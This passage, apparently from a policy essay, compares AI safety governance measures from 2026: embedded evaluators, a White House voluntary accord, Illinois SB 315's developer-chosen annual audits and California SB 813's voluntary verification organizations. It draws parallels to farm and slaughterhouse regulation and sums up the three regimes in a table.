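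In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators who are always present could see much more than occasional visitors. But presence alone has limits. Officials in British slaughterhouses watch every working day and still refer few cases for prosecution. It would also matter whether a company could dismiss an evaluator it disliked.

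Later that month President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The companies will also meet to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common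 government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

The accord adds an outside check where there might have been none, and its signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. But for now the companies write the standard together, much as egg producers did through their trade association.

#### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. It goes beyond similar laws in California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. A regulated company's support can be a sign of regulatory capture, but it can also mean that the company already does most of what the law requires, or wants its competitors to have to do the same.

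The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A developer can change its framework, and even weaken it, without anyone's consent, but it must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days.

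The developer also hires the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the auditor may still want to be hired again next year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer can limit note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

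Only the state's attorney general can seek the main fines, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework enforceable but also gives the developer a reason to promise little in it. The law protects employees who report dangers, whereas several farming states have tried to punish people who expose animal abuse.

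The Illinois General Assembly also let developers comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated it. The federal standard must include equivalent audits and be at least as strict on reporting incidents. Meeting it leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. The Act creates no new right to sue, so a patient harmed by an AI would have to rely on existing law.

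She would probably have to do so anyway. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If the town's AI shortened lives slowly by ending treatment too early, the harm might never come from a single incident, no matter how many people died.

#### California

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By then the agency must also set procedures for suspending organizations with conflicts of interest. An approved organization may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. No company has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's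 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

Earlier drafts offered companies a much larger reward for taking part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave "civil immunity" for harm caused by an AI that a private body had certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification was at first a defence to a claim for injury or property damage. A later draft created a presumption that the developer of a certified AI had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators dropped both provisions.

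Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI caused harm. Courts in England treat official farm codes in a similar way. Under the first draft, an AI's certificate could defeat a claim by a patient in the imagined town even if she proved that the AI had treated her carelessly. Under the law as passed, a court would consider the certificate along with the evidence about her hip.

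| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The companies, meeting together | Each developer, for itself | The agency identifies standards with help from working groups; assessors propose methods |
| Who picks the assessor | No government-appointed auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an assessment |
| Penalty for a breach | None in law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None merely for failing to meet a standard |
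| Legal protection from compliance | None | Meeting a designated federal standard satisfies this Act only | An audit counts as evidence |

California's agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". The law doesn't reserve a place in the working groups for people whose care or livelihood depends on an AI system, so they could have a smaller formal role than the single advocate on a Canadian farm code committee.
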